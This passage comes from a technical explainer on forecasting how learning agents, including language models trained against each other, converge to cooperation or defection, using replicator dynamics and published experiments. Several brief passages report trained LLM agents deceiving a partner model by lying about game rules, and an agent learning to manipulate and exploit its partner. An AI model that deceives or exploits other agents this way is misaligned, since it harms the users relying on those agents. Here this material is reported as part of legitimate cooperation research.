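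Adding a third action can remove this agreement. Golman and Page construct three-action games in which best-response learning and the replicator equation lead to different equilibria from almost every starting point. The difference comes from actions that do well at first but badly once they spread. Under best-response learning, only the best action grows, but under the replicator equation, any action that beats the average does. The replicator equation can therefore give the second-best action a lasting lead while one of these temporarily successful actions is still the best.

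Mixing two rules can also produce an outcome that neither produces alone. Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, studied a population that learns by imitation. Under one rule, an agent is more likely to copy an action the more it pays, which gives the replicator equation. Under the other, it copies an action only if that action is currently the best. The game has five actions:

- Action 1 is the best reply at first, but only because it exploits agents that play action 5.
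- Action 2 pays well if almost nobody plays actions 3 or 4.
- Actions 3 and 4 are safer. Action 4 does better early on, and action 3 needs fewer players to become self-sustaining.
- Action 5 is disastrous for anyone who plays it.

If every agent copies only the best action, actions 3 and 4 disappear as fast as action 5 does, and the population ends up at action 2. Under the replicator rule, nearly every other action grows at the expense of action 5, and the population eventually ends up at action 3. If agents sometimes use one rule and sometimes the other, actions 3 and 4 survive long enough to keep action 2 from taking over, but they don't grow fast enough for action 3 to overtake action 4, so the population ends up at action 4.

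Golman proves that this happens from almost every starting point, even if agents use one of the rules only very rarely. But the proof lets the payoff for action 5 become arbitrarily bad, so it shows only that mixing rules can change the outcome, not that it usually does. In a three-action game that Golman and Page took from experiments with people, the two rules led to different outcomes from only a small fraction of starting points. Forecasting each learner type separately and averaging the results is still unreliable in games with several equilibria, because the average can miss the actual outcome completely.

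### When the equation never settles

In some games, the average path never settles at a rest point, even when nothing disturbs it. Sato and Crutchfield studied rock-paper-scissors with a reward for ties that could differ between the two agents. In one version, the first agent got 0.5 for a tie and the second got −0.5, and neither forgot past rewards. With the same payoffs and learning rule, the agents followed regular loops from some starting policies and moved chaotically from others.

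Adding forgetting did not remove the problem. With 1% forgetting per step and a tie reward of 0.5 for the first agent, the agents settled into a repeating cycle when the second agent's tie reward was 0.025 and moved chaotically when it was −0.365. Over the whole range of rewards tested, chaos was common.

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting point grows in proportion to e^(λt), where the rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If the starting error is 0.001 and the largest acceptable error is 0.1, a forecast lasts for about 4.6/λ units of time. Measuring the starting policies ten times more accurately extends this only to about 6.9/λ.

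Averages can remain predictable for much longer. Sato and Crutchfield note that if agents don't forget and their path stays away from pure policies, its long-run average equals the Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, each agent then plays each action a third of the time, even if nobody can predict which action it will favour next month. But this depends on small learning steps. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes agents that share resources and learn with fixed step sizes. Their motion is chaotic, and even their average payoffs are worse than at equilibrium because they keep failing to coordinate.

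Chaos can occur even when each agent has only two actions. The replicator equation cannot be chaotic with two such agents, because two probabilities describe their state and smooth paths in a plane cannot cross. It can be chaotic with three, and *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) gives an example. The argument about crossing paths also fails for learners that move in finite steps, and *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaotic learning with only two players and two actions.

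Larger groups are generally harder to forecast. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) examined games with random payoffs and many possible actions. As the number of players grew, the range of settings in which learning converged to a stable rest point shrank to zero.

In that model, every player affects every other. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) uses the same Boltzmann Q-learning equation as earlier sections, but each agent plays only against its neighbours. Stability depended on the number of neighbours, the exploration rate and how strongly the agents' payoffs opposed each other, but not on the total number of agents. Agents settled with little exploration in nearly zero-sum games, but needed more when their payoffs were less opposed. The theory is exact only for a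 very large number of actions, but simulations of smaller games agreed with it. A market with thousands of agents can therefore be easier to forecast than one with twenty, if each agent in the larger market deals with only a few others.

These studies average over randomly drawn payoffs, and few such games have a dominant action for every player. When every player has one, the replicator equation leads all of them to play it, however many players there are. Chaos is therefore a reason to doubt forecasts for games with cycles or many competing actions, but not in itself a reason to doubt a forecast of defection in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

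### Games whose payoffs change

A game's payoffs can also change while the agents are learning, for example when a platform alters its fees. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) tested how well replicator-type learners adapt to such changes, using a version of rock-paper-scissors. One of the three pairings had six times the usual stakes, and every 3,000 iterations the high stakes moved to a different pairing. At equilibrium, an agent plays the action outside the high-stakes pairing 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time.

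Because the replicator equation loops in such games, Zhang and colleagues averaged the learners' policies over the whole run, which normally gives a result close to equilibrium. This worked until the game first changed. The averages still included all the behaviour from the old game, so they moved only slowly towards the new equilibrium, and more slowly still after the second change. An alternative called Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, in which an action can become more common even if nobody currently uses it, adjusted quickly each time.

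The delay occurs because the average includes behaviour from before the game changed. If the game changes after 3,000 iterations, the old behaviour makes up half of the average at iteration 6,000 and a tenth at iteration 30,000. If the game changes every 3,000 iterations, the average never catches up with current behaviour.

In a second test, the stakes changed gradually over more than two million steps, and Zhang and colleagues tracked a Cross learner's current policy instead of an average. Each change pushed the learner onto a wider loop, closer to pure policies, where it almost stopped trying some of its actions. After 2.1 million steps, it was further from equilibrium than an agent that chose at random.

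The same weakness can make defection outlast its cause. Suppose two agents have defected for a long time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and an operator then adds 3 to the payoff for cooperating, which makes cooperation dominant. Under the replicator equation, the small probability of cooperating shrank as e^(−t) before the bonus and grows as e^(2t) after it, so the agents need about half as long to recover as they spent defecting. A real Cross learner may stay locked into defection and never discover the bonus, while Boltzmann exploration limits the delay.

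### Testing a forecast

A forecaster can check all of this by running the learners, but the test is informative only if the forecast could fail it. The following procedure uses the pair of Cross learners from the second section, which start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating and use a step size of 0.001.

1. Write down the end state, the time and the horizon before running anything. For this pair, the forecast might be that both agents' probabilities of cooperating fall below 0.1 after about 15,000 rounds and stay there until round 100,000. The horizon should match how long the agents will actually learn. If the equation cycles or is chaotic, forecast an average over a stated period instead of an end state.

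2. Use many starting points and several random seeds for each. If runs from the same start end differently, chance is deciding the outcome. If each start always leads to the same end, the basins of attraction are. For Q-learners, vary the initial Q-values as well as the policies. Barfuss and Meylahn used 1,000 random starts and a horizon of two million steps, and they also recorded when 40% of the pairs had reached the cooperative strategy.

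3. Report the uncertainty that remains. Barfuss and Meylahn used the Wilson interval, which works even when a result is close to 0% or 100%. If 80 of 100 pairs cooperate, the 95% interval runs from 71% to 87%. With 800 of 1,000, it narrows to between 77% and 82%. If none of 100 pairs cooperates, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

4. Break the assumptions one at a time. Change the batch size or step size to see whether noise is responsible for the result, give one agent twice the learning speed of the other, and change the payoffs partway through if they could change in deployment.

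5. Compare the forecast with a simple one that every pair will always defect. One way to score both is to take the squared difference between the forecast probability of cooperation and the actual result (1 or 0) and average it over all runs, so that lower scores are better. If 80% of pairs end up cooperating, a forecast of 45% scores 0.28 and "always defect" scores 0.80. If only 2% cooperate, "always defect" scores 0.02, and a forecast of 10% does worse, at 0.026. In a game where nearly every pair defects, predicting defection correctly is therefore little evidence that the equation adds anything.

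6. Decide in advance what counts as a miss, and count different kinds separately. For the Cross learners, a pair that is still cooperating at round 100,000 is a miss on the end state. A pair that falls below 0.1 before round 7,500 or after round 30,000 is a miss on timing, if the forecaster allows an error of a factor of two. A pair that reaches defection and later leaves it is a miss on stability. Runs that haven't settled by the horizon should stay in the total, because dropping them would hide the long metastable phases that the equation is most likely to get wrong.

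## Forecasting language models trained against each other

A language model has billions of parameters, but only a few of its outputs matter in a simple game. If a prompt asks it to answer A to cooperate or B to defect, the model gives each answer a score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two actions, the probability of cooperating is:

x = exp(z_C) / [ exp(z_C) + exp(z_D) ]

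This is the Boltzmann formula at a temperature of 1, with logits in place of Q-values. Training changes the parameters, which changes the logits and therefore x. Whether x follows the replicator equation depends on how the training rule changes the logits.

### Two ways to move a logit

Let G be the average payoff from cooperating minus the average payoff from defecting, against the partner's current policy. Plain policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the agent's average payoff. For the cooperation logit that effect is x(1 − x)G, and for the defection logit it is the opposite. The gap between the logits therefore changes at a rate of 2x(1 − x)G. Since x changes at x(1 − x) times the rate of the gap, the factor x(1 − x) is squared, as it was for the agents that chose their partners:

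dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)² G

Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes instead of how much the logits change. It raises each logit by the amount by which that action's payoff exceeds the average, so the gap changes at a rate of G:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) G

This is the replicator equation for two actions. Multiplicative-weights updates, which multiply each action's probability by exp(step size × payoff) and then rescale, give the same result when the steps are small. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that, for any number of actions, natural gradient ascent matches the replicator equation, while gradient ascent on softmax weights only resembles it.

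The two rates always have the same sign, but plain policy gradient is slower by a factor of 1/[2x(1 − x)]. That factor is 2 at x = 0.5 and about 50 at x = 0.99. The table shows how long it takes for two agents' probability of cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma to fall to 0.5, calculated from the two equations with the same step size.

| Initial probability of cooperating | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
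|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 0.999 | 3.7 | 254 |

Starting closer to full cooperation adds little to the time to defection under replicator dynamics but multiplies it under policy gradient. A model that almost always cooperates at first could therefore look stable for most of a training run.

The times are only a rough guide for real models. Developers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a small gradient doesn't always produce a small step. A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning in one situation changes its behaviour in others.

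The replicator equation and plain policy gradient agree on the direction in which each agent's policy moves, which is enough to predict defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not the outcome of the Stag Hunt. Suppose one agent starts by hunting stag with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3. Under the replicator equation, both end up hunting hare. Under plain policy gradient, the first agent's nearly pure policy changes so slowly that the second has time to catch up, and both end up hunting stag.

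### Neural replicator dynamics

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) introduces an algorithm based on this difference. It moves each action's logit by the action's advantage (its estimated value minus the policy's average value) and skips the gradient through the softmax. This changes one line of the usual method and works with neural networks. When there is a single state, each action has its own logit and all the payoffs are known, the algorithm is identical to multiplicative weights.

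Hennes and colleagues motivated their new algorithm with a game of Matching Pennies, modified to include a third action that always lost. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Plain policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed action grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of multiplicative weights stayed constant. By the time the opponent switched, policy gradient chose the newly correct action so rarely that it could hardly recover. The new algorithm also got closer to equilibrium, and faster, in three card games where the rewards reversed during training.

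Faster adaptation doesn't help agents cooperate, and in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma it only makes them defect sooner. The algorithm's convergence guarantees don't cover this game, because they concern average policies in two-player zero-sum games and the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't zero-sum.

Neural replicator dynamics also makes updates noisier when agents learn from sampled actions. An action with probability 0.01 appears in about one sample in 100, so its update needs a weight of 100 to be right on average. In plain policy gradient, this weight cancels against the factor that makes learning slow. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the weight doesn't cancel in neural replicator dynamics, which causes the extra noise. The paper proposes limiting the weight, which gives a range of algorithms between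 the two methods.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep a model close to its starting policy. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the starting model cooperates with probability x₀, the replicator equation becomes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) { G − β [ ln(x/(1 − x)) − ln(x₀/(1 − x₀)) ] }

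At the rest point, each action's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(payoff/β), so:

x/(1 − x) = [ x₀/(1 − x₀) ] exp(G/β)

If the starting policy is uniform, the rest point is the quantal response equilibrium at temperature β. Plain policy gradient has the same rest point because it multiplies the same bracketed term by a different positive factor.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, G is −(1 + x) when both agents cooperate with probability x. For two models that initially cooperate 95% of the time, the formula gives:

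| Penalty strength β | Probability of cooperating at the rest point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 |

These illustrative figures were computed from the equation, not measured in a language model. As with a temperature, only the ratio of payoffs to β affects the result. The remaining cooperation comes from the starting model, and the agents would still earn more by defecting.

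The protection also depends on keeping the same reference model. If a developer trains at β = 1 until the policy settles, makes the result the new reference and repeats, cooperation falls from 0.95 to 0.76, 0.44, 0.19 and then 0.07. Garrido-Merchán describes regularised Nash dynamics, a method that updates the reference policy so that the agents approach an equilibrium of the unpenalised game.

### Language models in self-play

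In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used such games to train four open language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. In each run, one model played both sides of a ten-round game and learned to maximise each player's own reward.

Piche and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They grouped complete games that shared a random seed. At each turn, they compared a player's discounted return with the average in the other games of the group. This comparison is a sampled version of the bracketed term in the replicator equation.

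The models played three games:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the actions A and B and did not name the game.
- In Split No-Comm, the players divided hats, books and balls. Each type of item was worth 1 or 10 per unit to each player, both players knew all the values, and they could not talk.
- In Trust-and-Split, they divided ten coins. Each player held a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The coins were worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each sent one message before making a claim.

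In both splitting games, players who together claim more than the supply receive shares in proportion to their claims. A player therefore gets more in that round by claiming more, whatever the other player does, so claiming everything is the dominant strategy. Players cooperate by letting whoever values an item more have it. The table gives the average payoffs per round for these two policies, derived from the rules of the games.

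| | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Greedy against a cooperator | Cooperator against a greedy player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 25 |

Each game has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and every model ended up greedy in all three. In the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, every model's average reward started above the reward for mutual defection and drifted down towards it. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to make the highest claim for every item, including those the other player valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully and then claimed all the coins.

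The penalty could hardly have prevented this, because its strength was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.001 in the other two games, where Piche and colleagues divided the rewards by 100. Under the rest-point formula, a one-point gain (before scaling) in those two games would multiply an action's relative weight by exp(10), or about 22,000.

### What the equation got right

The one-shot replicator equation predicts the right direction in all three games. But the models played repeated games and could see earlier rounds, so the equation for agents with memory is more appropriate, and it also allows cooperation. Grim Trigger is stable in the infinitely repeated versions of these games if the discount factor is above about 0.5, 0.33 and 0.18 respectively. In the splitting games, players know what is at stake before they make a claim, so the threshold depends on the rounds in which a player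 gains most from greed. In Trust-and-Split, for example, a player with the losing hand gains 5 by claiming everything, then loses an average of 22.5 in every later round because both players are greedy. If that player can also lie about its hand and be believed, it gains 10 and the threshold rises to 0.31. Piche and colleagues used discount factors of 0.9 in the first two games and 0.96 in the third.

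The models may have learned to defect because they punished defection too little at the start of training, which put them in defection's basin of attraction. The fixed length of ten rounds could also explain the defection, since nobody can punish a defection in the last round, but this is less likely because Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained with games of random length.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator immediately raises an agent's payoff by 2. If the agent then returns to cooperation but its partner is less likely to cooperate in the next round, the agent's expected loss is 3 times the drop in that probability, multiplied by the discount factor of 0.9. Defection leaves the agent worse off only if the partner's probability of cooperating falls by more than 74 percentage points, and a model that is merely friendly does not react that strongly.

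In the splitting games, the Qwen models' rewards briefly rose above those of greedy players, then fell as the models collapsed to greedy play. The Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play. A simple equation with one probability of cooperating would not predict the Qwen models' temporary rise.

Treating the two hands in Trust-and-Split as separate situations can produce a temporary rise in average reward. Suppose a model chooses between claiming 5 coins and claiming all 10. The larger claim always yields 1.67 more coins, which are worth 16.7 points with the winning hand and 1.67 with the losing hand. Under the replicator equation, the model learns to be greedy ten times faster with the winning hand. If it initially makes the larger claim 10% of the time with either hand, its average reward rises from 27.5 to about 34, because more coins go to the player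 who values them more. The reward then falls back to 27.5 as the model becomes greedy with the losing hand too.

The same reasoning applies to high- and low-value items in Split No-Comm, and it is consistent with cooperation not rising in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the stakes don't differ in this way. But this explanation came after the fact, and it doesn't account for the difference between the Qwen models and the others. Nor could anyone have predicted the agents' use of honest messages from a payoff table that left messages out. Anyone who had stopped a Qwen run at its peak would have reported that training was making the model more cooperative.

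### Momentum and stale data

The equation also doesn't give the number of training steps. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) addresses timing for a single model with a fixed reward by approximating the average reward during GRPO training as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring that gradually settles.

Momentum, which carries part of each parameter update over into the next, gives the system inertia, so the reward changes slowly at first. Stale data has a different effect. If the model generates its training examples with an older copy of itself, its updates respond to where the policy used to be. This adds inertia and weakens the damping, so the model can overshoot. Let κ be the strength of the pull towards the final reward, η the learning rate, μ the momentum and N the number of steps between refreshes of the older copy. The approximation becomes unstable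 when:

κηN > 1 − μ

Ghosh and colleagues tested this on a small softmax policy choosing among eight responses. With κ = 0.12, η = 0.3 and μ = 0.8, the limit is about 5.6 steps between refreshes. Momentum of 0.9 would halve it. As the data became more stale, the reward went from a smooth approach to overshooting and then to oscillation. The oscillations stayed bounded because the rewards themselves have a maximum and a minimum.

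They also trained three language models on school mathematics problems. The formula fitted the training rewards with an R² of at least 0.91. Using 16 attempts per problem instead of 4 reduced the scatter but left the average path about the same. All of these runs were in the stable range, so none of them tested the prediction of oscillation in a language model.

The good fit is weak evidence that momentum caused the slow start. Even without momentum, the replicator equation produces a slow start, a rapid change and a plateau when an agent begins near a pure policy. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the momentum and checking whether the delay changes.

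With two learners, the reward is no longer fixed either. Agents trained on stale games learn from old versions of both themselves and their partners, which should worsen the moving-target problem. Ghosh and colleagues' threshold doesn't cover this case, so it is worth recording how often the training data is refreshed and looking for oscillations.

### Models with separate parameters

Piche and colleagues' runs used self-play rather than independent training. Both players had the same parameters, so each update changed both at once and neither could learn faster than the other. The results therefore test the one-population replicator equation, but provide little evidence about what happens when two companies train different models at different speeds. As in the previous section, such differences matter much less where defection is dominant than in the Stag Hunt.

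*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, against each other. Each copy updated its own small set of added weights using proximal policy optimisation, a common policy gradient method. The agents played 20 rounds at a time and saw only the previous round's actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pairs converged to mutual defection, with an average payoff of 1.

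In Chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Each of ten runs settled on one of the two equilibria where one agent swerves and the other goes straight. The agents began as the same model, but training gave them opposite roles, which the one-population equation can't represent. The two-player equation predicts that the agents will split, but not which one will swerve, as with the Hawk-Dove learners in the previous section.

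The replicator equation fails more completely if one agent learns to influence the other's learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one agent, called a shaper, a running count of past outcomes and updated the shaper only after its partner had been updated several times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the shaper learned to steer its partner into a position the shaper could exploit. In the Stag Hunt, shaping improved coordination. A forecast that assumes each agent treats the other as part of the environment would miss both effects.

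The two agents in these experiments learn separately but start from the same weights, and the experiments are small by current standards. They support a forecast of defection for ordinary reward-maximising training in a game like this, but are much weaker evidence about large models from different developers.

### Training methods that change the outcome

The simplest remedy is to reward both players for the sum of their payoffs. Piche and colleagues found that models trained this way earned 49.9 per round when playing each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. But against greedy models they earned 17.5 while their partners earned 50.6, so the remedy works only if every developer adopts it.

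A penalty for harmful behaviour has no effect in GRPO if it is the same for every attempt in a group, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. A constant added to every payoff in the replicator equation cancels in the same way. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) make this point about GRPO in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, where they used it with penalties for being exploitable, colluding and harming others. They recommend calculating the penalty separately for each attempt, but their pseudocode subtracts one shared penalty from every attempt in a round. That would also cancel, so it is unclear how much the penalties contributed to their results.

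Piche and colleagues' main remedy, Advantage Alignment, keeps the agents self-interested but changes how they assign credit. Let Aₜ be the agent's advantage at turn t and Bₜ its partner's. Instead of Aₜ alone, the update uses:

Aₜ + λγBₜ Σ γ^(t−k) Aₖ, where the sum runs over earlier turns k

The constant λ sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well so far, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help the partner, but if it has done badly, training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. This produces reciprocity similar to Tit-for-Tat.

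Qwen-2.5-7B agents trained this way earned about 2.96 per round when playing each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against an opponent that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected. The table gives their average payoffs over eight runs in the other games.

| | Two greedy agents | Two aligned agents | Aligned agent against a greedy one | Greedy agent against an aligned one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
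| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 109.8 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents with ordinary GRPO against fixed partners in Trust-and-Split. Agents trained against an aligned agent learned to cooperate, while those trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. Some lied about the rules, for example by insisting that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. The outcome therefore depended on how the partner responded to greed rather than on its size.

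The method is not reliable yet. In each splitting game, two of the eight runs ended at greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Each agent's developer also needs to know the partner's advantages during training, though the finished agent doesn't need them, so competing companies would have to agree to share them.

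In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without sharing that information. They trained small sequence models, not language models, in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, without being told which, so it learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it.

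This adaptability made the agents vulnerable to extortion, in which one player rewards cooperation just enough to keep the other cooperating on unequal terms. When two agents tried to extort each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and training reinforced the change. Weis and colleagues confirmed these two steps separately by training an agent to extort a fixed adaptive partner and then training two extortionists against each other.

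The mixture of partners was essential, because agents that trained only against each other converged to mutual defection, as the language models had. Adding an agent's own past versions as partners is apparently not enough. When Piche and colleagues trained language models against stored earlier copies of themselves, without the Advantage Alignment term, every run ended in greedy play. A forecast therefore has to include every partner an agent meets in training, even those that never learn. It also has to include what the agent knows about them, because Weis and colleagues' agents went back to defecting when they were told at the start of each game whom they were playing.

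## Forecasting which deployed models spread

A released language model usually keeps the same weights until its developer replaces it. An agent built on it can react to what happens during a game, but its losses don't retrain it. For such agents, the replicator equation can describe only changes in each model's market share, and only if users and firms shift towards the models that earn more.

### What the equation assumes about users

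Take any two models i and j. Dividing each model's growth by its share and subtracting removes the market average, which leaves:

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = s [ (Ax)ᵢ − (Ax)ⱼ ]

The constant s measures how strongly users respond to a difference in payoff. If s is 0.5 per month and one model earns 0.2 more per round than another, its share grows by about 10% a month relative to the other's.

Someone with several months of data on market shares and earnings could test this by checking whether the ratios grow in proportion to the payoff gaps, with about the same s for every pair of models. They might not, because users rarely see what other people's agents earn, they also care about price and speed, and many take whichever model comes with their software. If s is close to zero, tournament results can't predict which model will spread. If s is positive but unknown, the equation can predict which model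 will gain share but not how quickly. The tournaments described below all assume that better earners gain users, but none of them measures whether this happens.

### From a tournament to a forecast

Suppose that half the agents in a market play Tit-for-Tat, half always defect, and each encounter is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Learning agents tend to abandon Tit-for-Tat, but these agents cannot. Their total payoffs are:

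| Payoff to | against Tit-for-Tat | against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always Defect | 14 | 10 |

When a share x of agents plays Tit-for-Tat in the ten-round game, Tit-for-Tat earns 9 + 21x on average and Always Defect earns 10 + 4x. Tit-for-Tat therefore spreads once x exceeds 1/17, or about 6%, so it takes over from an even split. In the one-round game, cooperators decline from any starting share. For n rounds the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), which is 1/3 for three rounds and about 0.5% for 100.

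The forecast also depends on which strategies the payoff table includes. A forecast of cooperation based only on Tit-for-Tat and Always Defect can fail when a third strategy is added. Suppose a developer releases an agent that plays Tit-for-Tat for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth. Against Tit-for-Tat, the new agent earns 32 and Tit-for-Tat earns 30. Against a copy of the new agent, they earn 28 and 27 respectively. Both earn 9 against Always Defect. The new agent therefore displaces Tit-for-Tat, and an agent that starts defecting in round nine would displace it in turn. If developers keep releasing agents that defect one round earlier, cooperation eventually disappears.

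With real models, the procedure is:

1. Define each type as a complete product, including the model version, the prompt and the settings.
2. Play every type against every other type and against itself, many times, with the stakes, error rate and number of rounds expected in deployment.
3. Put the average payoffs in a table, with one row and one column per type.
4. Look down each column. If a type earns more against itself than any other type earns against it, a population made up of that type is a stable rest point.
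5. Run the equation from the current market shares, then from other starting shares to find the basins of attraction.
6. Resample the recorded games, rebuild the table and repeat, to see how often the outcome changes.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, carried out most of these steps for a small open model, Gemma-3-12B. They gave it three different instructions: to maximise its payoff (neutral), to do so without deceiving anyone (benevolent), or to deceive for its own benefit. Each pairing played 15 Prisoner's Dilemmas of 30 rounds, in which 10% of actions flipped by accident. The table they print, apparently for agents that could send each other messages, gives the average payoff per round:

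| Payoff to | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The benevolent type earns the most in every column, so the equation leads to an entirely benevolent population from any mix that includes it. But its smallest lead is only 0.01, and when Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their games 2,000 times, the benevolent population was stable in only 70% of the resulting tables. Without messages, the neutral population was stable in 86% of tables and the deceptive one in 26%.

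The names of the types also do not reliably indicate welfare. According to the table, a neutral population earns 2.33 per round, more than the 1.90 earned by the benevolent population that would replace it.

### Tournaments of written strategies

The largest set of comparable forecasts comes from a design by Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and ChatGPT-4o then turned the strategies into Python programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, one asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first answer, and one disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation.

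Selection took place in a population of 12 agents, each labelled aggressive, cooperative or neutral. For every match, each agent drew a strategy at random from the set for its label. After all the agents had played each other, one agent was chosen to copy itself, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced a randomly chosen agent. This procedure, called a Moran process, was repeated until only one label remained.

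Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), used four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table shows how often the population ended up entirely aggressive, as a range across models and prompts. "Aggressive majority" means the population began with eight aggressive agents and two of each other type, and "noise" means that 10% of actions flipped.

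| | Equal mix | Equal mix, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If payoffs made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Willis and colleagues | 4–19% | 15–37% | 35–66% | 41–63% |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, Western models | 2–27% | 14–40% | 12–65% | 52–77% |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, Chinese models | 1–23% | 25–44% | 17–70% | 55–80% |

All three studies also report whether cooperative or neutral agents won more often. That comparison matters less, because neutral strategies cooperated with cooperative ones in nearly every round.

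These percentages reflect both payoff advantage and luck, and luck matters a lot in a population of 12. With the direct prompt, for example, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperate, so they earn 1 per round from almost everyone, while its cooperative strategies earn 3 from each other. When eight of the 12 agents are aggressive, a cooperative agent earns about 54% more in total than an aggressive one. The replicator equation would predict cooperation from this start, but 19% of the runs ended in aggression. The standard formula for a Moran process gives 20% for these payoffs, so chance alone explains the gap between the equation and the simulation.

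A small population also changes the payoffs, because an agent doesn't play against itself. For ChatGPT-4o with the direct prompt, Willis and colleagues found that aggressive agents earned 1.81 against each other and cooperative agents earned 1.55 against them. In a very large population, the non-aggressive types would spread once they made up about 24% of it. They made up 33% of the aggressive-majority population, but that was only four agents, so each had just three cooperative partners. The total payoffs were therefore almost equal, at 21.37 for an aggressive agent and 21.38 for a cooperative one. Aggression won 66% of the runs, which is what chance would give.

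A market with thousands of users is closer to the replicator equation than to this simulation, so the payoffs are a better basis for a forecast. The three studies give noise-free payoffs for 30 combinations of model and prompt. In 21 of them, cooperative agents earn more than aggressive ones against both types, so they would spread from any starting share in a population of just those two types. In the other nine, cooperative agents need a minimum starting share to spread, which ranges from almost nothing to 29%. The equation does not predict that aggression would win from an even split in any of the 30 combinations.

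Noise weakens this conclusion. In the noisy games of Willis and colleagues, the aggressive agents still did no better than the cooperative ones against either type, but the gaps were often only a few hundredths of a point. Most of their aggressive outcomes under noise therefore reflect the starting mix. With some of the newer models, however, selection does favour aggression under noise. Qwen3-Max with the direct prompt ended in aggression in 44% of runs from an equal mix and 77% from an aggressive majority, and GLM-5.1 with the disguised prompt did so in 41% and 80%. Both results are well above chance with 500 runs each.

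The prompt can matter as much as the model. In noise-free runs that started with an aggressive majority, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended in aggression 12% of the time with the direct prompt and 59% of the time when it had rewritten its strategies. But the rewritten strategies were less hostile. Two aggressive agents each earned 2.43 per round instead of 1.00, much closer to the 3 for full cooperation, so an "aggressive" end state does not always mean mutual defection.

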